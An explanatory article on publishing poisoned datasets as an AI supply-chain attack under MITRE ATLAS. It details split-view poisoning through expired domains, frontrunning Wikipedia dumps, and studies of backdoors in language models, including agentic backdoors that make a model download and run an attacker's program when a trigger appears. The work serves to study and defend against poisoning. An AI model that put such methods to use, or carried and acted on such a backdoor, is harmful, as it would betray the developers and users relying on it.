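# Publishing poisoned datasets as an AI supply-chain attack (MITRE ATLAS AML.T0019)

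## What is a poisoned public dataset, and how does MITRE ATLAS classify the attack?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that an AI model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. When the poisoned examples are in a public dataset, they can reach every developer who downloads it, and the attacker doesn't have to break into anyone's systems. This is a supply-chain attack because the tampering happens at a supplier, and customers then bring the poisoned data into their own systems.

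Poisoning happens before or during training. In evasion, another common attack, the adversary feeds deceptive inputs to a model already in use, without changing the model itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is drafting a shared vocabulary for such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

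According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, poisoned data may cause errors on chosen inputs, introduce biased or unsafe behaviour, lower a model's overall performance, or plant a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a classifier might read traffic signs correctly, except that it mistakes any stop sign with a small yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. If the developer's test images contain no such stickers, the classifier's accuracy will look normal, but the attacker can still cause the error at will by putting a sticker on a stop sign.

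An attacker can plant such a backdoor by adding mislabeled pictures of stop signs with stickers on them, which a careful reviewer might spot. But MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an earlier description of the technique, also covers attacks that change only the underlying data and leave the labels alone. Checking that each label matches its picture does not protect against these attacks.

Developers accept this exposure mostly because they need so much data. A model that matches pictures to text may need hundreds of millions of captioned images, and a large language model needs more text than any company could commission. Even a small team that fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further on a narrow task) often takes its examples from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload datasets. Private data can also be poisoned, because companies often hire outside labelling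 services, and MITRE notes that an adversary can modify the labels those services produce.

### Whom the user of a public dataset trusts

Large public datasets come in two main forms. A URL-list dataset consists of web addresses with labels or captions, and each user downloads the content separately. The best-known example is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It contains more than five billion image addresses with captions, but no images. Publishing only the addresses avoids the cost of storing the images and some of the legal trouble of copying them.

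Anyone who trains on LAION-5B also has to trust the current owner of every domain on its list of web addresses, and domains change hands when their registrations lapse. Whoever compiled the list, or more likely the software that filtered it, checked what each address delivered at the time, but users get whatever the server sends when they download the data.

A snapshot dataset is a stored copy of web content as it stood at set times. For example, the Wikimedia Foundation publishes regular "dumps" of Wikipedia's text. Everyone who downloads a given dump should receive the same files, so users depend on the Foundation to store and serve the copy faithfully rather than on thousands of separate web servers. Because almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, users also rely on volunteers to remove bad edits before the copy is made, since later corrections don't change that dump.

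*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes an attack on each form, which it calls "distributed" and "centralized" datasets. Split-view poisoning targets distributed datasets by changing the content behind a listed address after someone has compiled the list. Frontrunning poisoning targets centralized datasets by changing an editable page just before a snapshot.

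### The technique and its change of number

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, organises ATLAS by tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of an attack, such as gaining initial access to a system, and a technique is a way to achieve that goal. Case studies describe sequences of techniques used in real incidents or in exercises by researchers.

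In MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* technique, which had the number AML.T0019 for several years, an adversary poisons training data and publishes it to a public location. The data may then enter a victim's system through an AI supply-chain compromise. The dataset may be new or a poisoned variant of an existing open-source one.

The July 2026 release of ATLAS does not include AML.T0019. In its place, MITRE has AML.T0115, "Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts", with a creation date of 31 July 2026. Its three sub-techniques cover datasets (AML.T0115.000), models (AML.T0115.001) and agent tools (AML.T0115.002), which are software that an AI agent can call to search, send email or run code.

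This looks like a merger of three older entries. *Publish Poisoned Models* was AML.T0058, and *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* was AML.T0104. AML.T0104 is also missing from the July release, and the new sub-technique for agent tools reuses much of its wording. The old numbers still appear elsewhere, including on D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive techniques, so a search for this attack may turn up either one. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so further changes would not be surprising.

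The definition changed slightly along with the number. The new text for datasets still covers both new and modified datasets, but it specifies what the attacker may manipulate (samples, labels, annotations or metadata). It also lists the channels as dataset repositories, code repositories, file-sharing services and "compromised data sources". That last item goes well beyond the usual meaning of publishing, and the split-view attack fits the definition only because of it.

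Under either number, publication is only the first stage of the attack. It belongs to MITRE's Resource Development tactic, in which attackers prepare what they will need later. The next stage is the data variant of AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010.002), when a victim takes in the dataset. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) follows when the victim trains on it. The victim carries out both later stages, and the attacker may have no way of knowing whether or when they will happen.

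Deleting a poisoned dataset from a repository protects future users but does not repair models already trained on it. MITRE warns that the resulting behaviour may persist in the trained model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible.

### Uploading a poisoned dataset directly

On the plainest reading, AML.T0019 describes someone who makes a dataset, poisons a small part of it and uploads it under a plausible name. Most of the examples have to be sound, or nobody would want to use the dataset.

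ATLAS includes a closely related case that involved a model instead of a dataset. In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model, to assert that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded the result, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the original's. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the unaltered model's by 0.1%, so an ordinary evaluation would have given users little reason for suspicion. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers disclosed the exercise.

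An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset must also get people to use it. Two other ATLAS techniques describe ways to do this. One is AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111), in which the attacker works from an established account with a history of honest projects and accumulates downloads, stars, forks and places in other people's dependency chains. MITRE stresses that these signals are authentic, so they pass both human and automated checks, including a developer's check of whether other people rely on the dataset.

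Impersonating a real organisation can serve the same purpose. In another exercise in the catalogue, a security researcher set up Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. Employees of those organisations mistook the accounts for official ones and asked to join, which gave the researcher full access to any models the employees uploaded.

In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), the attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it, and then pushes a malicious update. Developers tend to check a component most carefully when they first consider it, so if a training script fetches the newest version of a dataset, the harmful version may never be checked as closely. MITRE's description covers all kinds of AI components and software but cites no case involving a dataset, so applying it to datasets is an extrapolation, though an easy one.

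### The split-view case study

The attacker Carlini and colleagues describe targets a dataset that developers already use and alters only the content it delivers, so the attacker doesn't need to invent a dataset or build a reputation. ATLAS includes their work as a case study, "Web-Scale Data Poisoning: Split-View Attack" (AML.CS0025). It lists researchers from Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and Robust Intelligence as the actors and ten web-scale datasets as the target. MITRE breaks the attack into six steps.

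| Step | ATLAS technique | Tactic | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0002.000) | Resource Development | The researchers download a dataset that consists of web addresses. |
| 2 | Acquire Infrastructure: Domains (AML.T0008.002) | Resource Development | They find expired domains among the addresses and buy them. |
| 3 | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Persistence | An attacker could prepare poisoned examples to replace the expired content. |
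| 4 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (AML.T0115.000) | Resource Development | An attacker could place those examples on the purchased domains. The researchers track requests instead. |
| 5 | Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) | Impact | Future downloads of the dataset would contain the poison. |
| 6 | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Impact | Models that train on those downloads would suffer its effects. |

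The researchers bought domains and received requests for the old addresses, which showed that people were still downloading the datasets. The chain is hypothetical from the third step, where an attacker would have made the poison. The researchers found that enough domains were for sale to carry out a successful attack on all ten datasets. MITRE credits them with showing that poisoning as little as 0.01% of the data can be enough, which for these datasets means 0.01% of the images.

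The split-view chain fits the ATLAS catalogue awkwardly in places. It has no step for supply-chain compromise, even though that is how poisoned data reaches the victim under the original definition of AML.T0019. PoisonGPT's chain includes that step directly after the upload. The split-view chain only implies the victim's download, between the fourth and fifth steps.

The label on the fourth step is also loose. The attacker publishes files on a few web domains, but the list that LAION or another publisher distributes as the dataset doesn't change. MITRE evidently still counts this as publishing a poisoned dataset, since its description of how adversaries acquire domains mentions replacing individual data points and links to the same sub-technique. When an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset directly, the developer can ask who made it and whether they deserve trust. In the split-view case,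 the developer may still receive poisoned data even if the dataset's publisher is entirely trustworthy.

### What "Demonstrated" means

Every technique in ATLAS carries a maturity rating, which MITRE introduced in September 2025 to grade the evidence behind a technique's use. The release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2025), define three levels:

- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
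- **Demonstrated**: it has proved effective in a red-team exercise (a test in which defenders play the attacker) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized**: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

MITRE rates the publication of poisoned datasets Demonstrated, and the publication of poisoned models and agent tools Realized. The renumbering does not seem to have changed the rating for datasets, because PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, a third-party record of the old entry, also lists AML.T0019 as "demonstrated". The parent technique, AML.T0115, is rated Realized, so a reader who stops there could easily conclude that criminals are known to have published poisoned datasets, which the Demonstrated rating does not support.

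MITRE rates two neighbouring entries, supply-chain compromise through data and training data poisoning in general, as Realized, but that rating doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has published a poisoned dataset. One of the incidents MITRE links to these entries is that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to produce abuse within a day. They poisoned its training data by talking to it and did not publish a dataset.

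Part of the gap between datasets and models may exist because poisoned datasets are harder to detect. The security firm ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face whose files opened a connection to an attacker's machine as soon as a user loaded them, and ATLAS lists this as a real incident. Investigators can find that kind of malware by inspecting the file. But a dataset that plants a backdoor can consist entirely of pictures or sentences, with no malicious code, and a developer who never gives the trained model the trigger won't see anything to report.

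## How can an outsider change a dataset that someone else publishes?

Most research on data poisoning assumes the attacker can already alter the training data, and measures the damage or tests a defence. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could alter data that someone else compiles and publishes.

The assumed attacker has little money, no unusual skill and no inside knowledge, but can read the published list of addresses, as anyone can. Everyone else is honest. The publisher gives every user the same list, and the download software fetches what is on it. The attacker can't add or remove addresses or rewrite captions, so the only option is to change what a small number of the listed addresses deliver.

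The attacker can't change the captions, which limits the attack. A model that learns to match images with text trains on pairs of the two, so an attacker who controlled both could create any false pairing. This attacker has to choose images to go with captions already on the list, and might look for cheap domains whose images have useful captions. The earlier experiments behind the often-quoted poison rate of 0.01% of the images assumed control of both, so Carlini and colleagues trained their own model and found that control of the images is enough.

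Split-view poisoning depends on users not checking the files they download against cryptographic hashes of the originals (short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes). Frontrunning depends on moderators needing some time to spot a bad edit, so an attacker can make the edit just before the copy is taken. The researchers left out attackers who break into websites, pressure their owners or tamper with unencrypted traffic. Those methods would only make the attacks easier.

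### Split-view poisoning through expired domains

The holder of a domain name pays a registrar for a limited term, and if the payments stop, the name eventually goes back on sale. Whoever buys it controls what every address under that name delivers. An image address that LAION listed in 2021 may therefore lead to a stranger's server a year later.

The buyer doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase gets the new content as long as the buyer keeps the domain registered. Earlier copies stay clean. Criminals were using lapsed domains in other ways long before this. For example, they have bought the old domains of defunct banks and domains from which other websites were still loading code.

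To find out how much of this was possible, the researchers examined ten datasets. Three (PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face) contain faces labelled with people's names, and the other seven pair images with captions. The researchers looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres in different places. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that it did not exist, so a domain whose server was merely down did not count. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale that August. They did not count domains held by squatters, who keep lapsed domains for resale, as buyable because buying from them tends to be slow and expensive.

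The researchers then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset's images a given budget could control. With $10,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in the least exposed dataset and 0.79% in the most exposed. The 2024 revision lowers the budget to $1,000 but repeats this range in its prose, so the range is best read as the result for $10,000. The true shares may be higher, since they asked for prices on only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset.

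A smaller share costs very little. LAION-400M lists about 408 million images. At the prices Google Domains charged in August 2022, the domains hosting 0.01% of them, or about 41,000 images, cost at most $60 a year, roughly 0.15 cents per image. The same sum would have bought the domains hosting 0.01% of the images in COYO-700M, a dataset of some 700 million captioned images. The price is low because registrars charge per domain name, regardless of how many images the domain hosts.

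Older datasets contain more expired domains, but a new dataset can be vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it came out, 30 August 2022. An attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.15% of its images, or about a million, for less than $10,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains they collected early on had expired before they released the list.

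### Who was still downloading

Buying a lapsed domain only works as an attack if people still download the dataset's images from it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six domains for each of the ten datasets, choosing the three available ones that hosted the most images and three more at random. From August 2022 they logged every request. They returned the standard "not found" response for every image address, so downloaders were no worse off than if the domains had stayed unregistered. The home page explained the study and offered to give the domain back to its previous owner, but nobody got in touch.

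About 15 million requests a month came in, or six every second. Search engines and other crawlers also visit old domains, so most of the work lay in separating them from people who were fetching a dataset. The researchers counted a download only if it passed two tests:

- A single internet address had to request at least 90% of that dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six.
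- At least half of that address's requests to those domains had to be for images in the dataset.

For Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of about three million images, 2,401 internet addresses sent 51,000 image requests a month. Only 64 of the addresses passed both tests, but they sent 28,000 of the requests. The order of the requests is further evidence that the researchers were seeing real downloads. Most people who downloaded Conceptual 12M, a larger dataset of the same kind, requested its images in the same random order in which the dataset lists them. A general web crawler would be unlikely to do this by chance. Also, 77% of all the traffic carried the outdated browser label that img2dataset, a popular tool for downloading such datasets, sends with every request.

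Across the ten datasets, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The revised paper gives the monitoring period as six months in one place and twelve in another, so the rate was between about 70 and 130 a month. The logs can't show how many of these downloads led to a trained model.

But the count probably misses many downloads. A team that spread its download over several IP addresses would fail the 90% test, and so would anyone who fetched only part of a dataset. People rarely download the billion-image datasets whole, and instead use smaller selections such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from one part of LAION-5B. Someone fetching such a selection would still receive whatever the purchased domains served.

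Newer datasets have fewer lapsed domains but more downloads, so an attacker has to choose between controlling a larger share of a dataset and reaching more of the people who download one. The researchers also searched two of the datasets and found no signs that anyone had already carried out the attack.

### Frontrunning Wikipedia's dumps

An attacker who buys a domain has lasting control over what it serves. On Wikipedia, a volunteer may undo an attacker's edit within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment will probably be gone by the time anyone copies the page. But Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and sends them to its dumps instead, so the attacker can aim to make the edit just before a dump copies the page.

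How much this matters depends on the model's training data. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Wikipedia makes up only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied text dataset.

When Carlini and colleagues did their study, a new dump of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and the 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, and each worked through its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. The order stayed the same from one dump to the next and the speed hardly changed, so an article's delay in the last dump was a good guide to its delay in the next one:

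*new snapshot time ≈ new start time + (previous snapshot time − previous start time)*

Wikimedia published each dump's start time as the dump began. Suppose, with invented times, that one dump started at midnight and reached a certain article at 09:10. If the next dump starts at 02:00, it should reach the article at about 11:10. An attacker edits the article at 10:50, and a volunteer reverts the edit at 11:30. Readers of the website can see the false text for forty minutes, but everyone who trains on that dump will get it. The attack fails if the dump reaches the article early, at 10:45, or if the volunteer reverts the edit by 11:00.

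The dumps did not record when each article was copied, so the researchers had to infer it. An article must have been copied between the last edit that appears in the dump and the first one that doesn't. For a quiet article those two edits may be days apart, but because each program copied articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow the gap. The resulting estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and using them to predict the next dump added an error of about 30 minutes in most cases. An attacker could therefore expect to come within about an hour of the true time.

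That is close enough to be useful, because volunteers do not always undo edits quickly. The researchers examined all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by the wording of editors' comments. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit they undid.

### What the 6.5% means

An edit can miss the dump in two ways. It may come too late, after the program has copied the article, or so early that someone reverts it before the copy. For each article, the researchers multiplied the two conditions for success and then averaged over all articles:

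*success rate = average of (1 if the edit is in time, 0 if it is too late) × (1 − chance of a reversion before the copy)*

An earlier edit is less likely to come too late, but volunteers have longer to find it. The researchers tried many time shifts, earlier and later, applying each to all the edits, and kept the best one. For English Wikipedia, the success rate was 6.5%.

The researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about the attacker's success. If they knew only that the program had copied an article between 11:00 and 11:50, they treated any edit after 11:00 as too late and still required an earlier edit to survive until 11:50. This probably explains much of the gap between 6.5% and the 32% of reversions that took over an hour. They also allowed the attacker only one attempt per article. Choosing the best timing with hindsight raises the estimate, although they expected that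 a real attacker could come close to that timing by studying more past dumps.

The 6.5% is a chance per edit, averaged over articles. An attacker who edited 1,000 articles could expect about 65 of those edits to end up in the dump. To poison 6.5% of all articles, the attacker would have to edit every article on Wikipedia within about a day, and Carlini and colleagues say that rate limits and bans would likely prevent this. They thought it unethical to edit Wikipedia for the study, so their estimate is based on how quickly volunteers dealt with ordinary bad edits. It doesn't show how volunteers would respond to a coordinated campaign. A few dozen edits from separate accounts seem a more realistic threat than thousands.

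Many smaller Wikipedias are more exposed than the English one. The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The rate was higher than in English for 22 of the 35. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so its timing is easier to predict. The lowest rates may reflect the method more than actual safety. In languages such as Slovak and Slovenian, edits are so infrequent that the researchers could not determine the copying times precisely, and their cautious assumptions then produced very low rates. The same limits and bans apply to these smaller Wikipedias, but developers have fewer alternatives to Wikipedia in most of these languages. The multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

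### How the dumps changed in 2026

Some of this is now out of date. In January 2026, Wikimedia (2026) stopped producing the mid-month dumps, which leaves an attacker one opportunity a month instead of two. It also began publishing a new set of exports and deprecated older XML files that contain the text of the pages.

Wikimedia's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* describes a new export design in which edits flow continuously into a stored table. A program later writes the XML files from that table instead of going through the articles one at a time. Wikimedia's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* describes a table that holds the current version of every page and is updated once a day. According to Wikimedia's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, the export starts on the 1st of the month. In a full run, exporting English Wikipedia with its complete edit history took just over 26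 hours.

This may not help much against frontrunning. If all pages in an export share one cutoff time, the attacker no longer has to forecast when each article will be copied. They would need to know only the cutoff, and a predictable one could make the attack easier. A prototype that Wikimedia ran in January 2024 required a setting called "publish_until", which suggests a common cutoff, though it is unclear whether the finished system kept it. Wikimedia gives reliability and simpler code as its reasons for the change and doesn't list poisoning.

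In August 2026, Wikimedia's download page still offered the old dumps every month, with a note recommending the new exports. Wikimedia's engineers had no plan to remove the "pages-articles" file, which holds the articles without their edit histories and is a natural choice for training a language model. Wikimedia has moved the old process to different infrastructure since the study, so its timing may be more or less regular than it was in 2022. The 6.5% figure describes the old process as it ran in 2022 and can't be applied to the new exports.

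### Common Crawl, where nobody reverts the edits

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a major source of text for language models, is vulnerable to a mixture of the two attacks. Like Wikipedia's dumps, it is a snapshot dataset, with a new crawl roughly every month. The crawl from September and October 2022 contained 3.15 billion pages from 34 million registered domains. Whoever runs each website controls its pages, and no volunteers check them. Carlini and colleagues note that someone who buys an expired domain from an earlier crawl can expect the crawler to return and store the new content. The buyer could also add links to other pages, which the crawler might follow, so the attack would not be limited to the expired addresses.

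The researchers did not carry out this attack, and their evidence on it is more limited than for the other datasets. The crawler seemed to visit domains less often once they had stopped responding properly. One of the domains the researchers had bought accounted for more than 90% of the responses the crawler recorded from all of them. The researchers' servers were returning "not found", which may have reduced the crawler's visits further.

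Common Crawl is also so large that an attacker could poison only a tiny share of it. One megabyte of text would be about 0.00000025% of that 2022 crawl. But few developers train on the whole archive. Most use filtered selections, and poisoned text that survives the filtering makes up a larger share of what remains. In CC-100, a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl, the same megabyte would be about 0.0012% of the English text but 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language with tens of millions of speakers for which CC-100 has only about ten megabytes.

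## What can the poison do to a model, and has it happened?

An attacker who buys a few domains or edits a few articles controls only a very small share of a dataset. To test whether so small a share can change a trained model, Carlini and colleagues trained one OpenCLIP model, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, on LAION-400M. Earlier researchers had poisoned such models on datasets of about three million images, less than a hundredth of the number LAION-400M lists.

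An attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers chose images that already had suitable captions and were on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced 1,000 of those images with poisoned ones. That is 0.00025% of the dataset's images, a fortieth of the 0.01% that MITRE quotes. In one test, they tried to make the model give a particular image a wrong label they had chosen, and succeeded 60% of the time. In the other, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a particular image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

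Each attack affected only an image that the attacker had picked in advance, so neither planted a backdoor. Later experiments have mostly dealt with language models and backdoors.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more tokens, so if an attack needed a fixed share, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 12 million poisoned tokens in a dataset of 12 billion, but 260 million in a dataset of 260 billion.

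Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

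They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The effect of the 250 documents stayed about the same across model sizes, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

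A likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so extra clean text dilutes the poison without teaching the model anything different about the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution.

The same pattern appeared in smaller tests. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the data. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the attack succeeded.

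But the figure of 250 comes from one simple backdoor, and more complex behaviour might take more documents. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers consider the gibberish attack unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining (the first stage of training) survives realistic post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant). When they kept training poisoned models on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

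An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

*relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poison rate)^a*

The poison rate is the share of tokens that are poisoned, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. In a simple mathematical model where everything varies smoothly, the exponent a would be 2, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. With either exponent, the damage depends on the share, so this kind of attacker needs more poison as datasets grow, though an attacker who wants only a narrow backdoor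 may not.

### How much poison survives data cleaning

Souly and colleagues put their poison straight into the training data. Text on the web first has to be crawled, extracted from its page and passed through filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would make it through:

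*inclusion probability = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%*

The three factors are the chances of passing each stage:

- **A place to post (0.034).** The researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive.
- **Text extraction (0.719).** When software reduced the pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments were still there.
- **Filtering (0.055).** Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Simple rules let through 28.8%, English-language checks 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier 47.1% of what was left.

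The filters judge whole pages, so a comment on an otherwise good page tends to pass with it. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%.

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Most would fail because the page didn't allow comments. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, and every website accepted the post, the same estimates imply about 6,300 attempts.

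The true number could be much higher. Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages instead of posting on real websites, so they couldn't measure how many posts a spam filter would block. They also tested only one filtering pipeline, and AI companies may crawl and filter the web differently.

The figure of 250 also doesn't apply directly to comments. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison, which is the type used in the 250-document result, but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

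The researchers also examined online advertising, where an attacker could pay to place text on many websites. This route failed because the advert text did not appear in the plain text extracted from the crawled pages, so it would never reach the training data.

Graf and colleagues object that earlier work focused on sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Comments could reach about twice that share of Common Crawl, but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to do so. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, a small source can also supply enough of them.

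Planting 250 of them in Wikipedia would still be hard. At a success rate of 6.5% per edit, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits within roughly a day, even before accounting for filtering, which is probably more than Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would allow.

### Whether the effect survives post-training

The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict. In the first, Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then tuned the models on clean examples of instructions and conversations. They measured the preference by comparing the probabilities each model gave to pairs of answers that differed only in the brand names.

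When 0.1% of tokens were poisoned, the largest model preferred the planted brand 71.5% of the time before instruction tuning, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After tuning, the poisoned model preferred it 54.0% of the time and the clean model 51.3%. Smaller models kept more of the effect after tuning, with the smallest keeping about 40% and the two largest less than 15%.

The second experiment, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), used models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make them issue a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained the models in three stages on clean data.

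One type of trigger tested was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the model would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. The file path trigger worked far better.

| Experiment, at 0.1% of tokens | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues: shift towards the planted brand, before instruction tuning | 18.6 points (65 million parameters) | 19.0 points (1.3 billion) |
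| The same shift, after instruction tuning | 7.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Hu and colleagues: success within 32 tries after post-training, file-path trigger | 13.1% (0.6 billion) | 92.7% (4 billion) |
| The same measure, rare-string trigger | 2.1% | 10.5% |

The backdoor hardly showed before post-training, because the raw models hadn't yet learned the format of the requests they would receive. In the largest model, with the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate reached 92.0% after the first post-training stage and barely changed in the next two. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also scored about as well as clean models on standard tests.

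Model size can't fully explain the difference between the two experiments, because their size ranges overlap and their trends run in opposite directions. Post-training can't fully explain it either, because Hu and colleagues' models went through more stages of it.

The trigger seems a better explanation. Instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, which is where a preference between brands shows up. A trigger may rarely or never occur in clean post-training data, in which case post-training would do little to remove the model's response to it. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining such a rare association through post-training.

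The two studies also used different measures. Graf and colleagues averaged a preference over many questions, so a weak remaining effect shows up as a few percentage points. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the model issued the command at least once in 32 tries. A chance of about 8% per try would be enough to produce the 92.7%, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed model would receive the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

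The form of the poison also mattered. With a different version, at the same poisoning rate and with the same file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was only 3.2%. Putting a brand preference and a backdoor through the same training process would help separate these explanations.

The 92.7% result is less alarming given the amount of poison used, which was about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of tokens. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker posting comments would need about 370 million attempts to get that many pages into a corpus. Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts, but only with the weaker trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of tokens, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. With twenty times as much poison, it did so on 0.8%, which suggests that chance plays a large part at these levels.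 Each figure comes from a single training run.

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success was still rising at 4 billion parameters, the largest size they could afford to train. Frontier models are much larger, so this is a long extrapolation. Some developers also add an intermediate stage of training on higher-quality data, and its effect on backdoors is unknown.

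### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues checked two of the ten datasets they studied for real attacks made through purchased domains. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset was released and whose images had also changed.

They had the original images for Conceptual Captions 3M, where they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. It belonged to a squatter who served advertisements. A stricter comparison turned up two more, but these had not really changed owners. Their registrations had lapsed for a time, and someone had saved the images in a new format.

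LAION-400M was harder to search because about 183 million of its images had changed by August 2022, across 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that looked malicious. This is decent evidence against a large attack on either dataset by that date, but weak evidence against a small attack or any attack in the four years since.

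Lists of real poisoning cases tend to mix different kinds of events. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes four "real-world" cases. Two are research demonstrations, one of them by Carlini and colleagues, and a third is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The fourth, the Pravda network, comes closest to a deliberate attack on public training data.

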